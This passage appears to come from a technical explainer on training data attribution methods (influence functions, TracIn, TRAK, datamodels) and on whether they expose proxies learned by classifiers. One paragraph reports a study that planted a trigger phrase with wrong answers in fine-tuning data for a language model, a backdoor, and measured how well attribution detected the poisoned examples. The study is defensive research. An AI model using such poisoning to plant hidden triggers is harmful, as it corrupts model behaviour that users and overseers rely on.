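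The factor 1 − *p* matters most for finding a proxy. If the model gives a training example's label a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. If it gives the label a probability of 0.23, the factor is 0.77, so that example counts 77 times as much, all else being equal. The same is true of neural networks trained on cross-entropy, as the previous section showed.

### How a proxy can come from examples with little influence

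Suppose a boat classifier is trained on 9,900 pictures of boats on lakes and 100 pictures of boats on trailers. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each lake picture and 0.23 on each trailer picture. If the other factors are equal, the lake pictures contribute 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 in total and the trailer pictures contribute 100 × 0.77 = 77. The lake pictures have more influence as a group, but the trailer pictures take the first 100 places in the ranking because each one contributes 77 times as much. The resemblance factor would favour lake pictures when the query is also a boat on a lake, but it would have to make up for that 77-fold difference. Thousands of well-fitted pictures can therefore cause a model to rely on water without any of them ranking high enough to seem important.

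Leave-one-out scores also miss the influence of a group of similar examples. If a training set contains several near-copies of a picture, removing one has almost no effect, because the model still learns the same thing from the others. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) make this objection to leave-one-out scores in general in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, so it would apply even to perfectly accurate scores. Adding up the individual scores doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of removing a group of related examples is generally larger than the sum of its members' separate effects, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey.

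The low measured influence of well-fitted examples may understate their effect on the model. An example with a tiny gradient has little effect on the parameters at that moment, but early in training the network's predictions for the lake pictures were uncertain too, and their gradients were large. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) argues that gradient-based methods systematically overlook examples with low loss, and that methods which use only the final parameters may never measure these examples at any other stage.

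### Self-influence

Self-influence is a training example's influence on the model's loss on that same example. In the logistic formula, the example is then both the training example and the test example, so the factor 1 − *p* is squared. The squared factor is about 0.59 for the example fitted at 0.23, almost 6,000 times as large as the 0.0001 for the one fitted at 0.99. A high self-influence score means the model fits the example mainly because that example was in the training set.

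This makes self-influence useful for finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a network and sorted the pictures by self-influence. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels with their own method, described below, but fewer than half with influence functions. They computed all the scores from the network's last layer only, because the full Hessian required too much computation.

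A picture that is consistent with the proxy and has thousands of others like it in the training set gets a low self-influence score, because the model would fit it just as well without having seen it. Sorting by self-influence therefore tends to bring up mislabelled and unusual pictures, much as sorting by loss does.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian is the hardest part of the influence function to compute. The pneumonia network from the first section had almost 7 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 48 trillion entries and take up nearly 200 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take even longer than computing it, since the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

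Koh and Liang approximated *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*q*, θ̂) without building the table. They repeatedly multiplied the Hessian by a list of numbers, and each multiplication took about as long as computing a gradient. The developer computes this approximation once for each query, then multiplies it by the gradient of every training example. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a newer alternative, EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature one layer at a time using much smaller matrices. Once those matrices are ready, it doesn't need the repeated multiplications.

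The calculation can still be slow. For a language model with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples, Guo and colleagues found that the original method took more than two hours per query. They reduced this to about 1.5 minutes, partly by using four processors and partly by scoring only the 1,000 training examples closest to the query in the model's internal representation.

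That shortcut loses many influential examples. When the researchers kept the nearest 50,000 candidates, these included close to 60% of the examples that the full search had ranked highest. With the nearest 5,000, the share fell to about 20%. Someone reading the fast search's results would mostly see examples that resemble the query, because the search considered no others.

### Following the query's loss through training

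TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, scores a training example by adding up how much the query's loss fell each time training used that example, rather than by estimating the effect of removing it. In an idealised version that trains on one example at a time, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss.

The formula follows from how training works. A step on example *z* changes the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. This lowers the loss on the query *q* by about η∇*L*(*q*)·∇*L*(*z*). If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the fit to *z* also improves the fit to *q*.

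Recording every step would be impractical, so the usable version relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σ ηᵢ ∇*L*(*z*, θᵢ) · ∇*L*(*q*, θᵢ)

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint *i*. This needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

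Including early checkpoints gives well-fitted examples more credit. Suppose the network's probability for a boat on a lake rises from 0.30 to 0.80 to 0.99 over three checkpoints. Its factors of 1 − *p* are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.01, which add up to 0.91. A boat on a trailer with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.23 has factors that add up to 2.62. If everything else is equal, the trailer picture counts about 3 times as much as the lake picture. With the last checkpoint alone, it would count 77 times as much.

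The choice of checkpoints therefore matters. Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched their step-by-step scores better than the final one. But *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, which brings back the original problem.

Even with several checkpoints, poorly fitted examples can dominate the lists. In their demonstrations on encyclopaedia articles and photographs, Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from the lists because these had strong scores for many unrelated queries. This made the lists easier to interpret, but it would also hide any misclassified examples that conflict with the proxy.

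### Comparing internal representations

An approach that needs less computation is to find training examples that the network represents similarly to the query. For each input, the network's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The developer compares the query's list with those of the training examples by distance, dot product, or cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude.

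Searching for training examples that the network represents similarly to the query uses no gradients, so it doesn't penalise well-fitted examples. For a boat on a lake, it might return other boats on lakes, including those with almost no loss. But *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method also ignores the training signal, which depends on the example's label, and the aspect of the query's behaviour that needs explaining. A list of lake pictures would show that the network represents them alike, which is some reason to test whether it relies on water, but it wouldn't show that those pictures caused the prediction.

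Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the category the model predicted for the query. The average was 37% for influence functions, 70% for the dot product of gradients, 89% for cosine similarity of the last hidden layer, and 99.6% for cosine similarity of gradients. This last method ignores the size of the gradients, so poorly fitted examples don't rank higher just because their gradients are large.

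These figures measure how sensible the examples look to a user, not whether removing them would change the prediction. A training example from another category can also influence the prediction. A method chosen because its examples look sensible could make a classifier that relies on a proxy look sensible too.

### Learning from many retrained models

The remaining approach is to retrain many times but make each run informative about thousands of examples at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets of the training data and recorded how strongly each network favoured the correct category for a query. They then fitted a simple equation:

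predicted output = *w*₀ + the sum of *w*ᵢ over the training examples in the subset

Each weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much including example *i* raises the output. The fitting procedure sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that most training examples have little relevance to a particular query. The same pool of networks works for every query, because only the recorded outputs differ.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day and the whole set in about a week. The weights also predicted what would happen when the researchers removed chosen training pictures. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training pictures was enough to make the networks misclassify the test picture.

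The size of the subsets determines which groups of pictures the method can detect. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar pictures for the network to recognise the plane, so the network's output hardly varies and each picture gets almost no weight, even if the group's total effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, and the equation then divides the group's effect among its members. A random half of the data leaves out all of a group of ten pictures about 0.1% of the time, while a random tenth leaves them all out about 35% of the time.

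Training on random subsets helps much less when a proxy appears in most of a category's pictures. A random tenth of a dataset with 9,900 pictures of boats on lakes still contains about 990 of them, so practically every network could learn to use the water. To see how a network behaves without the proxy, the developer would have to suspect it first and deliberately leave out those pictures.

Datamodels also describe the average behavior of many networks trained by the same procedure, so a developer checking one finished model learns about it only if it behaves like the others.

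Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the results of datamodels with far fewer networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Approximate the network near its trained parameters by a linear model, so that each example's gradient serves as its list of features.
2. Compress these lists, which can have millions of entries, by multiplying them by a random matrix.
3. Apply a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed lists.
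4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset. This helps with duplicates and other redundant examples.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest slightly.

On CIFAR-10 and a set of question-and-answer pairs, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models as well as datamodels did, with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. But step 3 multiplies each training example's score by 1 − *p*, so the score of a picture with *p* = 0.99 is still multiplied by about 0.01. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the approximations introduce large errors, but TRAK can still separate examples with large influence from those with little. It is therefore accurate enough to find the most influential examples, but not to measure a proxy spread thinly over thousands of examples.

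### Costs and current use

| Method | What it computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Change in the query's loss when one example is missing | One training run per example, multiplied by the number of seeds |
| Influence function | Estimate of that change from the final parameters | An approximate inverse-Hessian calculation per query and a gradient per training example |
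| TracIn | Fall in the query's loss credited to each example during training | A gradient per training example at every checkpoint |
| Representation similarity | Closeness of internal activations | One pass through the network per example, without gradients |
| Datamodels | Weights fitted to the results of training on random subsets | Often tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| TRAK | Approximation of those results from compressed gradients | A handful of training runs and a gradient per example for each |

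Researchers still use most of these methods, often in newer versions. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) tested TRAK, TracIn, influence functions with EK-FAC, and SOURCE in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. SOURCE is a newer method that combines influence functions with following the training process. For large language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists approximating the Hessian, compressing gradients and following the training trajectory as the main ways to reduce the computation needed for influence estimates. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a software library for applying such methods to these models.

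The methods often rank the same training examples differently, so researchers need a standard for comparing them. They usually use Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method's scores predict the ranking of outputs from models retrained on random subsets of the training data. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The original test used 100 subsets and trained five models on each. Vary and colleagues got equally accurate results with two to five times fewer runs, but the check still requires training the model many times, which limits it to small models.

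## How far can influence rankings be trusted?

A list of influential training examples helps with debugging only if those examples influenced the prediction. The obvious check is to remove them, retrain the model, and see whether the prediction changes. Only some lists pass this check, partly because the methods that produce them measure different things.

### Three choices behind an influence score

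In September 2026, Li and colleagues argued that an influence score depends on three choices:

- **The behaviour measured**, such as the query's loss or the raw score for its category.
- **The change to the training data**, such as removing an example or giving it extra weight.
- **The imagined retraining**, which can be anything from a single gradient step to a full training run.

Methods that make different choices can produce different rankings even if each is perfectly accurate. To show this, the researchers trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The model's loss has a single lowest point, so they could find the new optimum after any change to the data and compute influence almost exactly. They ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence for each of 1,000 queries, varying one choice at a time, then ran a smaller version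 of the experiment with a neural network on CIFAR-10.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of training pictures that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the closest rival category | 0.747 | 0.944 |
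| Behaviour | Loss and raw score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Retraining | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Retraining | One gradient step and full re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

A τ of 0.408 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.043 means they agree on about 52%, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The last row matters most in practice. Multiplying gradients, as TracIn does at each checkpoint, estimates the effect of a single step, while the influence function estimates the effect of re-optimising, so a developer who gets different lists from two such methods can't conclude that either is faulty. The tops of the lists agree somewhat better than the full rankings. For the one-step and re-optimised rankings on FashionMNIST, the top 5% of each had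 an overlap of 0.38, where 1 means identical and chance would give at most 0.05.

Approximation error is a separate problem. To isolate it, Li and colleagues kept all three choices fixed and compared each estimate with the exact answer to the same question. The estimates extrapolate linearly from the trained model, so they became less accurate as the gradient step or the extra weight grew. Estimates of the raw score did not lose accuracy with larger gradient steps, because in logistic regression that score changes linearly with the parameters.

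### The dispute over deep networks

Much of the early research on this question treated every mismatch between influence estimates and retraining results as an error in the estimates. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence functions on networks of increasing size. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time, and briefly continued training after each removal. They measured how well the estimated order matched the order of the actual changes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relationship.

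On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network of 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one of 44,000, and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For a test image with a typical loss, the correlation in ResNet-50 was 0.19 on digits and 0.09 on CIFAR-10. The estimates were also worse for training images further down the ranking.

The training settings mattered too. On a small flower dataset, the correlation was 0.97 when the researchers trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. But some networks on CIFAR-10 did better without weight decay.

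The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. Correlations were below 0.15, but Basu and colleagues doubted the reference they had used for comparison. When they continued training without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

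1. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one the original network reached, while the influence function considers only the area around the trained parameters.
2. The damping constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible also acts as a penalty on moving the parameters.
3. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer.
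4. The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The software only approximates the inverse-Hessian calculation.

Only the last two are errors in the usual sense, and in most of the neural networks tested they were at least ten times smaller than the others. The first three reflect a difference between the question that retraining answers and the one that the influence function answers. Bae and colleagues called the quantity it does approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it for a training example *z*, they start from the trained parameters θˢ and look for the parameters θ that minimise

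(1/*n*) Σ *D*ᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training set, where *D*ᵢ measures the change on example *i*. The second rewards a higher loss on *z*, which imitates forgetting it. The third penalises changes to the parameters, where λ is the damping constant. The result describes how the network would change if it fit *z* less well but kept its other predictions nearly the same.

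The table shows the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and three references, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

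Each figure is based on only 20 removed examples, so the individual values are imprecise, but the PBRF's advantage is consistent. The researchers chose those examples at random, whereas Basu and colleagues removed the ones with the highest estimated influence, whose effects should be easier to detect. This may be one reason the correlations with retraining are even lower here.

Bae and colleagues' reply has held up fairly well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as the quantity to approximate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, since that task doesn't require predicting the exact effect of retraining.

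The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is less suitable for finding out where a proxy came from. Suppose a boat classifier already relies on water. The PBRF starts from that classifier and penalises changes to its predictions, so it can't show whether training without certain pictures would have produced a classifier that ignores water.

### Training is random

Retraining also gives a different model with each random seed. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of the first two pictures of one category. One of those pictures got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected inconsistent sets of examples across random seeds.

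Other studies have found more stable rankings. For models pretrained on synthetic tables, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports stability scores across seeds and checkpoints of 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces components of language models to their training data, also found highly consistent rankings. But stability doesn't show that a ranking is right. *From Behavior to Provenance* notes that two methods can each give reproducible results and still disagree about which examples matter.

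Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness as part of the definition of influence. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and each run draws one model from it. An example is influential if removing it changes that distribution. There are several ways to measure the change:

- Mean influence is the shift in the average result.
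- Variance influence is the change in how much the results differ between runs.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the whole distribution moves, including any change in its shape.

Different measures of influence can rank different examples highest. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs, so that point had the highest Wasserstein influence, which measures change in the whole distribution of predictions. On handwritten digits, influence functions were used to find examples whose removal would change the variance of predictions without changing the mean much, and retraining without those examples confirmed the effect.

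Variance could matter for proxies, because whether a network relies on one can depend on the random seed. For instance, Chou and Hoang's two-layer model learned the correct rule at some point in 23 of 30 runs on the same task. An example could make learning the correct rule more or less likely without visibly affecting most runs.

In this view, the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining comes mostly from noise, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new mathematical justification for influence functions that doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss. Under certain conditions, the effect of an example's weight, tracked through every step of a long training run, approaches the influence function's estimate, except in directions where the loss is flat.

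Vary and colleagues measured how much the noise affects evaluations that retrain on random subsets of the data. They divided the variance caused by the seed by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The ratio, λ, was 3.43 for a network on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for a language model on QNLI, a set of question-and-sentence pairs. If each subset's result is an average over *R* training runs, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

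On CIFAR-10, a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. On QNLI, it would reach 0.92 with a single run. Random subsets differ in many examples at once, so the noise between runs must be far larger relative to the effect of removing a single example.

Randomness in training can make it unclear which of two examples matters more. Panda and colleagues describe one harmful example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is 0.1 points for both. A developer who retrains once should remove the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more by removing the second.

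### Rankings that pass the removal test

A ranking can identify the cause of a behaviour when a small, distinct group of examples is responsible. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, they planted a trigger phrase in a particular context and paired it with a wrong answer. The trained model gave the wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with the trigger in that context.

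The researchers then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained. When they used TracIn with the raw score of the wrong answer as the behaviour, 84% of the removed examples were poisoned, and the model's rate of wrong answers fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when exactly the poisoned examples were removed. TRAK with the same behaviour found only 20% of the poisoned examples, and removing its top 500 had no effect.

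TracIn's success depended on choosing an output measure and a query that captured the right behaviour. With the loss on the whole response instead of the raw score, the share of poisoned examples it found fell to 56% on average, with large differences between seeds. On a detection measure where a random order scores about 0.1 and a perfect one scores 1, TracIn scored 0.87 on queries that contained the trigger, with the wrong answer as the target, but 0.17 on questions without the trigger, with the correct answer as the target. A developer who doesn't know about the trigger would probably start with ordinary questions like these, and the ranking would not lead back to the poisoned examples.

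The best behaviour to measure also depends on the method. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used 5,000 pictures with verified labels as queries. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the top 10% of each ranking.

| Method | Loss | Raw score | Margin over closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function | 65% | 49% | 78% |
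| Single gradient comparison | 51% | 39% | 51% |

Similarity of internal representations found 22%, close to the 20% expected from a random selection. Removing the top 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the raw score and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. Small differences in accuracy mean little here, because removing a random 1% of the pictures lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10% did.

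### Scores without a single query

Developers who want to check a whole training set often combine influence scores into one number per example. Myrtakis and colleagues compared four TracIn-based ways to do this on image and tabular data. Self-influence was the best of the four at finding wrong labels. It worked well when wrong labels were spread evenly across the categories and made up more than 10% of the data, but did worse when they were rarer or affected only one category.

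None of the four influence scores reliably found anomalous examples. In one test, the researchers added pictures of a single type of clothing to a set of handwritten digits and labelled them all as the same digit. The networks learned to give these pictures the assigned label every time, but the scores couldn't separate them from normal examples. This resembles a proxy, since a group of similar pictures taught the network a rule unrelated to the intended concept. However, self-influence did detect examples of a rare category in a dataset with only two categories. In one dataset with more categories, it found all such examples in the first epoch, but the scores added up over all of training missed nearly all of them.

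Adding up influences can also hide an example's effect, because positive and negative influences cancel. Suppose a training picture of a boat on a lake strengthens the link between boats and water. This lowers the loss by 0.04 on each of ten validation pictures of boats on lakes and raises it by 0.04 on each of ten pictures of boats on trailers. The training picture's total influence is zero, so it appears irrelevant even though it affects all twenty predictions. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.04. The score that added up positive and negative influences performed worst in the comparison, which Myrtakis and colleagues attribute to cancellation.

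A training picture that strengthens a proxy should often help on validation examples where the proxy agrees with the label and harm on those where it conflicts. These effects can cancel when influence is averaged across all the examples. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the signs, which show whether the picture helps or harms. A developer who suspects a particular proxy can keep the signs by adding up the influence on each group separately.

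### Removing 10,000 images

Poisoned examples can be few and distinctive, but a network usually learns an ordinary concept from thousands of pictures. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tested whether a network needs the pictures ranked most influential. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and studied two concepts, snakes and a visual pattern in which fine detail borders a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background.

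To find out whether a network had learned a concept, Konz and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from the network's internal activations. They then used TRAK with 20 networks to rank the training images by their importance to the probe's predictions, and trained new networks and probes without the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images. Even without the top 10,000, roughly 8% of the training set, probes at the same layer detected both concepts as accurately as before. They concluded that learning a concept depends on a broad range of images rather than a few special ones.

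The study used only one type of network and one attribution method, so a poor ranking could also explain why removal had no effect. The test set for the visual pattern held only 20 images. The researchers also trained each new probe on the original concept images, including pictures of snakes, so the probe's success shows that the network's features can still separate snakes from other things, but not that the network learned about snakes from the remaining images.

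Even so, the result fits what the previous section suggested about proxies spread over thousands of well-fitted examples. It is also compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures could reverse the prediction. This is because a few training pictures can decide a single borderline prediction even when the general rule behind it comes from thousands of others.

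### Reading a list of ten

A list of the ten most influential examples shows their order but not how much each one matters, so a developer should also look at the scores. If the scores drop steeply after the first few examples, those examples may have had an unusual effect. If the tenth score is almost the same as the thousandth, the list is close to an arbitrary sample from a large group, and another seed could produce ten different pictures. Konz and colleagues found mostly similar scores among their concept images and suggest this as a reason that removing some of them made no difference.

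A developer can compute the ranking for several training runs to see which examples consistently rank near the top. To test whether those examples matter, the developer can remove them as a group, retrain with several seeds, and compare the query's results with those from models trained on the full dataset. This test follows Panda and colleagues, who call a group influential if removing it has an effect distinguishable from the ordinary variation between runs. The developer can also compare that effect with the effect of removing random groups of the same size.

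If removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the network changes the prediction, those examples contributed to it, although a person can still misread what they have in common. If the prediction doesn't change, the ranking may be wrong, or the network may have learned the same thing from many other similar examples. Suppose the ten top-ranked pictures all show boats on water, and removing them has no effect. The developer can then train on a set without any of the water pictures, or with many more boats on land, and see whether the prediction changes.

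## When has inspecting examples exposed a proxy?

Researchers have used influential examples to expose proxies in hospital records, X-rays, photographs and text. In most cases, they had planted the proxy themselves or had started with a prediction they knew was wrong, so they knew roughly where to look.

### Four children among 20,000 patients

In 2017, Koh and Liang reported one of the clearest successes. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient, such as age, length of stay and test results.

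The data included only 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children in the data. This raised the readmission rate among children from 12.5% to 75%, and the model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

The usual way to check a logistic regression model is to read its coefficients, the weights it gives each feature. This didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards its mistake,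 and the fourth pushed against it. A further calculation estimated that, of these children's features, the "child" feature contributed most to their influence.

The result was clear because only four training patients shared the query's "child" feature, whereas thousands of pictures share the water in the boat example. It also depended on the choice of query, because the four children would probably have had little influence on the prediction for a typical adult. Koh and Liang knew which patients to expect, but a developer who didn't might well have noticed the pattern, given the gap in the scores and a feature that explicitly marks children.

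### Two models with the same right answer

Influential examples can also show that two classifiers reach the same answer in different ways. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish on 900 photographs of each. One was Inception v3, a deep network pretrained on a large photo collection, with only its last layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that compared images pixel by pixel.

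The support vector machine and the Inception network both correctly classified a test photograph of a fish. For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the test image, and those that differed most had almost none. Among the closest images, fish mostly helped the model classify the photograph correctly and dogs mostly hurt. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images that Inception had picked up on the distinctive features of clownfish.

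The conclusion about the support vector machine is well supported because it rests on a pattern across the whole training set, but the conclusion about Inception rests on only two pictures. Photographs of clownfish often show a reef as well as orange and white stripes, and the researchers didn't test which of these the network used.

### Finding wrong labels

Koh and Liang's third case is about wrong labels, not a proxy. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails in a given order and correcting any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats, checking in order of self-influence found the wrong labels sooner than checking in order of training loss or at random.

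Self-influence probably did better than loss because it also reflects how unusual an example's features are. When a mislabelled email is full of rare words, the model can learn to fit its wrong label, because few other emails contain those words with the correct label. The email's loss is then modest, but its self-influence can stay high.

The method works less well when many correctly labelled examples are also unusual. Jørgensen and colleagues took two datasets containing flipped labels and, for one misclassified query in each, listed the ten most harmful training images. All ten had flipped labels in the handwritten digit dataset, but only three did in the chest X-ray dataset, where the harmful images included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. These results come from one query per dataset, but they show how much harder a list of medical images can be to interpret.

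### When the proxy is missing from the query

Heatmaps, a common alternative to influential examples, highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a prediction, so they can't highlight a proxy that the input doesn't contain. Bacha and George (2025) constructed an example of this limitation in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, but not of cows, and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows.

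For one such mistake, a standard heatmap method called Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the absence of the square had caused the mistake. Bacha and George then ranked the training images by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the query's. The most influential images showed sheep with red squares. To find which part of an influential image mattered, the researchers calculated how much its similarity score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting heatmap, drawn on the training image instead of the query, highlighted the square.

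The square would also have been easy to see in a few random training pictures of sheep, but the second heatmap added evidence that the network had used it. Bacha and George checked such heatmaps separately on CIFAR-10. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of a picture's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, this lowered the query's loss by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% of pixels raised it by 0.08.

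The ranking method also mattered. When the researchers ranked images with influence functions instead of cosine similarity, the top images were often outliers or had high loss, which made them hard to interpret.

In another experiment, they varied the share of training pictures of dogs that contained a coloured square from 0% to 100%, then tested the network on pictures of ships with the same square. As the share rose, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and the heatmaps highlighted the square more strongly. But the network still recognised dogs without squares until nearly all the training dogs had one. Ordinary test pictures would therefore have given little warning, and only someone who already suspected the square would think to add it to a ship.

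### Looking for patterns across many influential examples

Some proxies are hard to highlight because they are relationships between words. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models often learn to predict that it does when the sentences share many words. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for this proxy in a version of BERT trained on 10,000 sentence pairs. They examined its predictions on examples from HANS, a diagnostic set in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second follows from the first only half the time.

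One query paired "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly output "yes". The most influential training pairs had nothing to do with managers or secretaries, but the two texts in each pair shared many words, such as "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". This suggested that the model had relied on shared words instead of interpreting the passive voice.

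Han and colleagues then measured the pattern across the whole training set by fitting a curve relating each pair's influence to its word overlap. A larger coefficient means that the most helpful and most harmful pairs have more overlap than those in between.

| Queries | Average coefficient for word overlap (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| HANS pairs where the model said yes | 3.28 |
| HANS pairs where the model said no | 3.30 |
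| 50 ordinary sentence pairs | 0.65 |
| HANS pairs whose correct answer is yes | 3.05 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the second sentence | 0.53 |

A removal test supported the ranking. Retraining without the most helpful 10% of examples lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. The meaning of the coefficients is less certain. The low value for ordinary pairs could mean that the model relies less on word overlap for ordinary sentences. But influential examples also tend to resemble the query, and every HANS query has complete overlap, so the resemblance alone could explain the difference. The coefficient was almost the same whether the model predicted yes or no, which suggests that it partly reflects the query's wording and not how the model used that wording.

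Han and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploited it. It may not even be necessary, because if the model learned a proxy from thousands of examples that it fits well, those examples may never rank among the most influential.

Counting the features of examples can also reveal a proxy that reading them misses. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, examined a classifier for toxic tweets. They read the tweets that most influenced its mistakes and noticed nothing unusual. They then calculated which words gave each tweet its influence and counted how often each word came up. The most frequent included "@", "!", "you" and "is", none of which makes a tweet toxic. The researchers then hid each of these in tweets that contained it.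 This changed 13.6% of predictions for "you", 12.5% for "is" and 10.5% for "@", compared with 1.8% for a random word.

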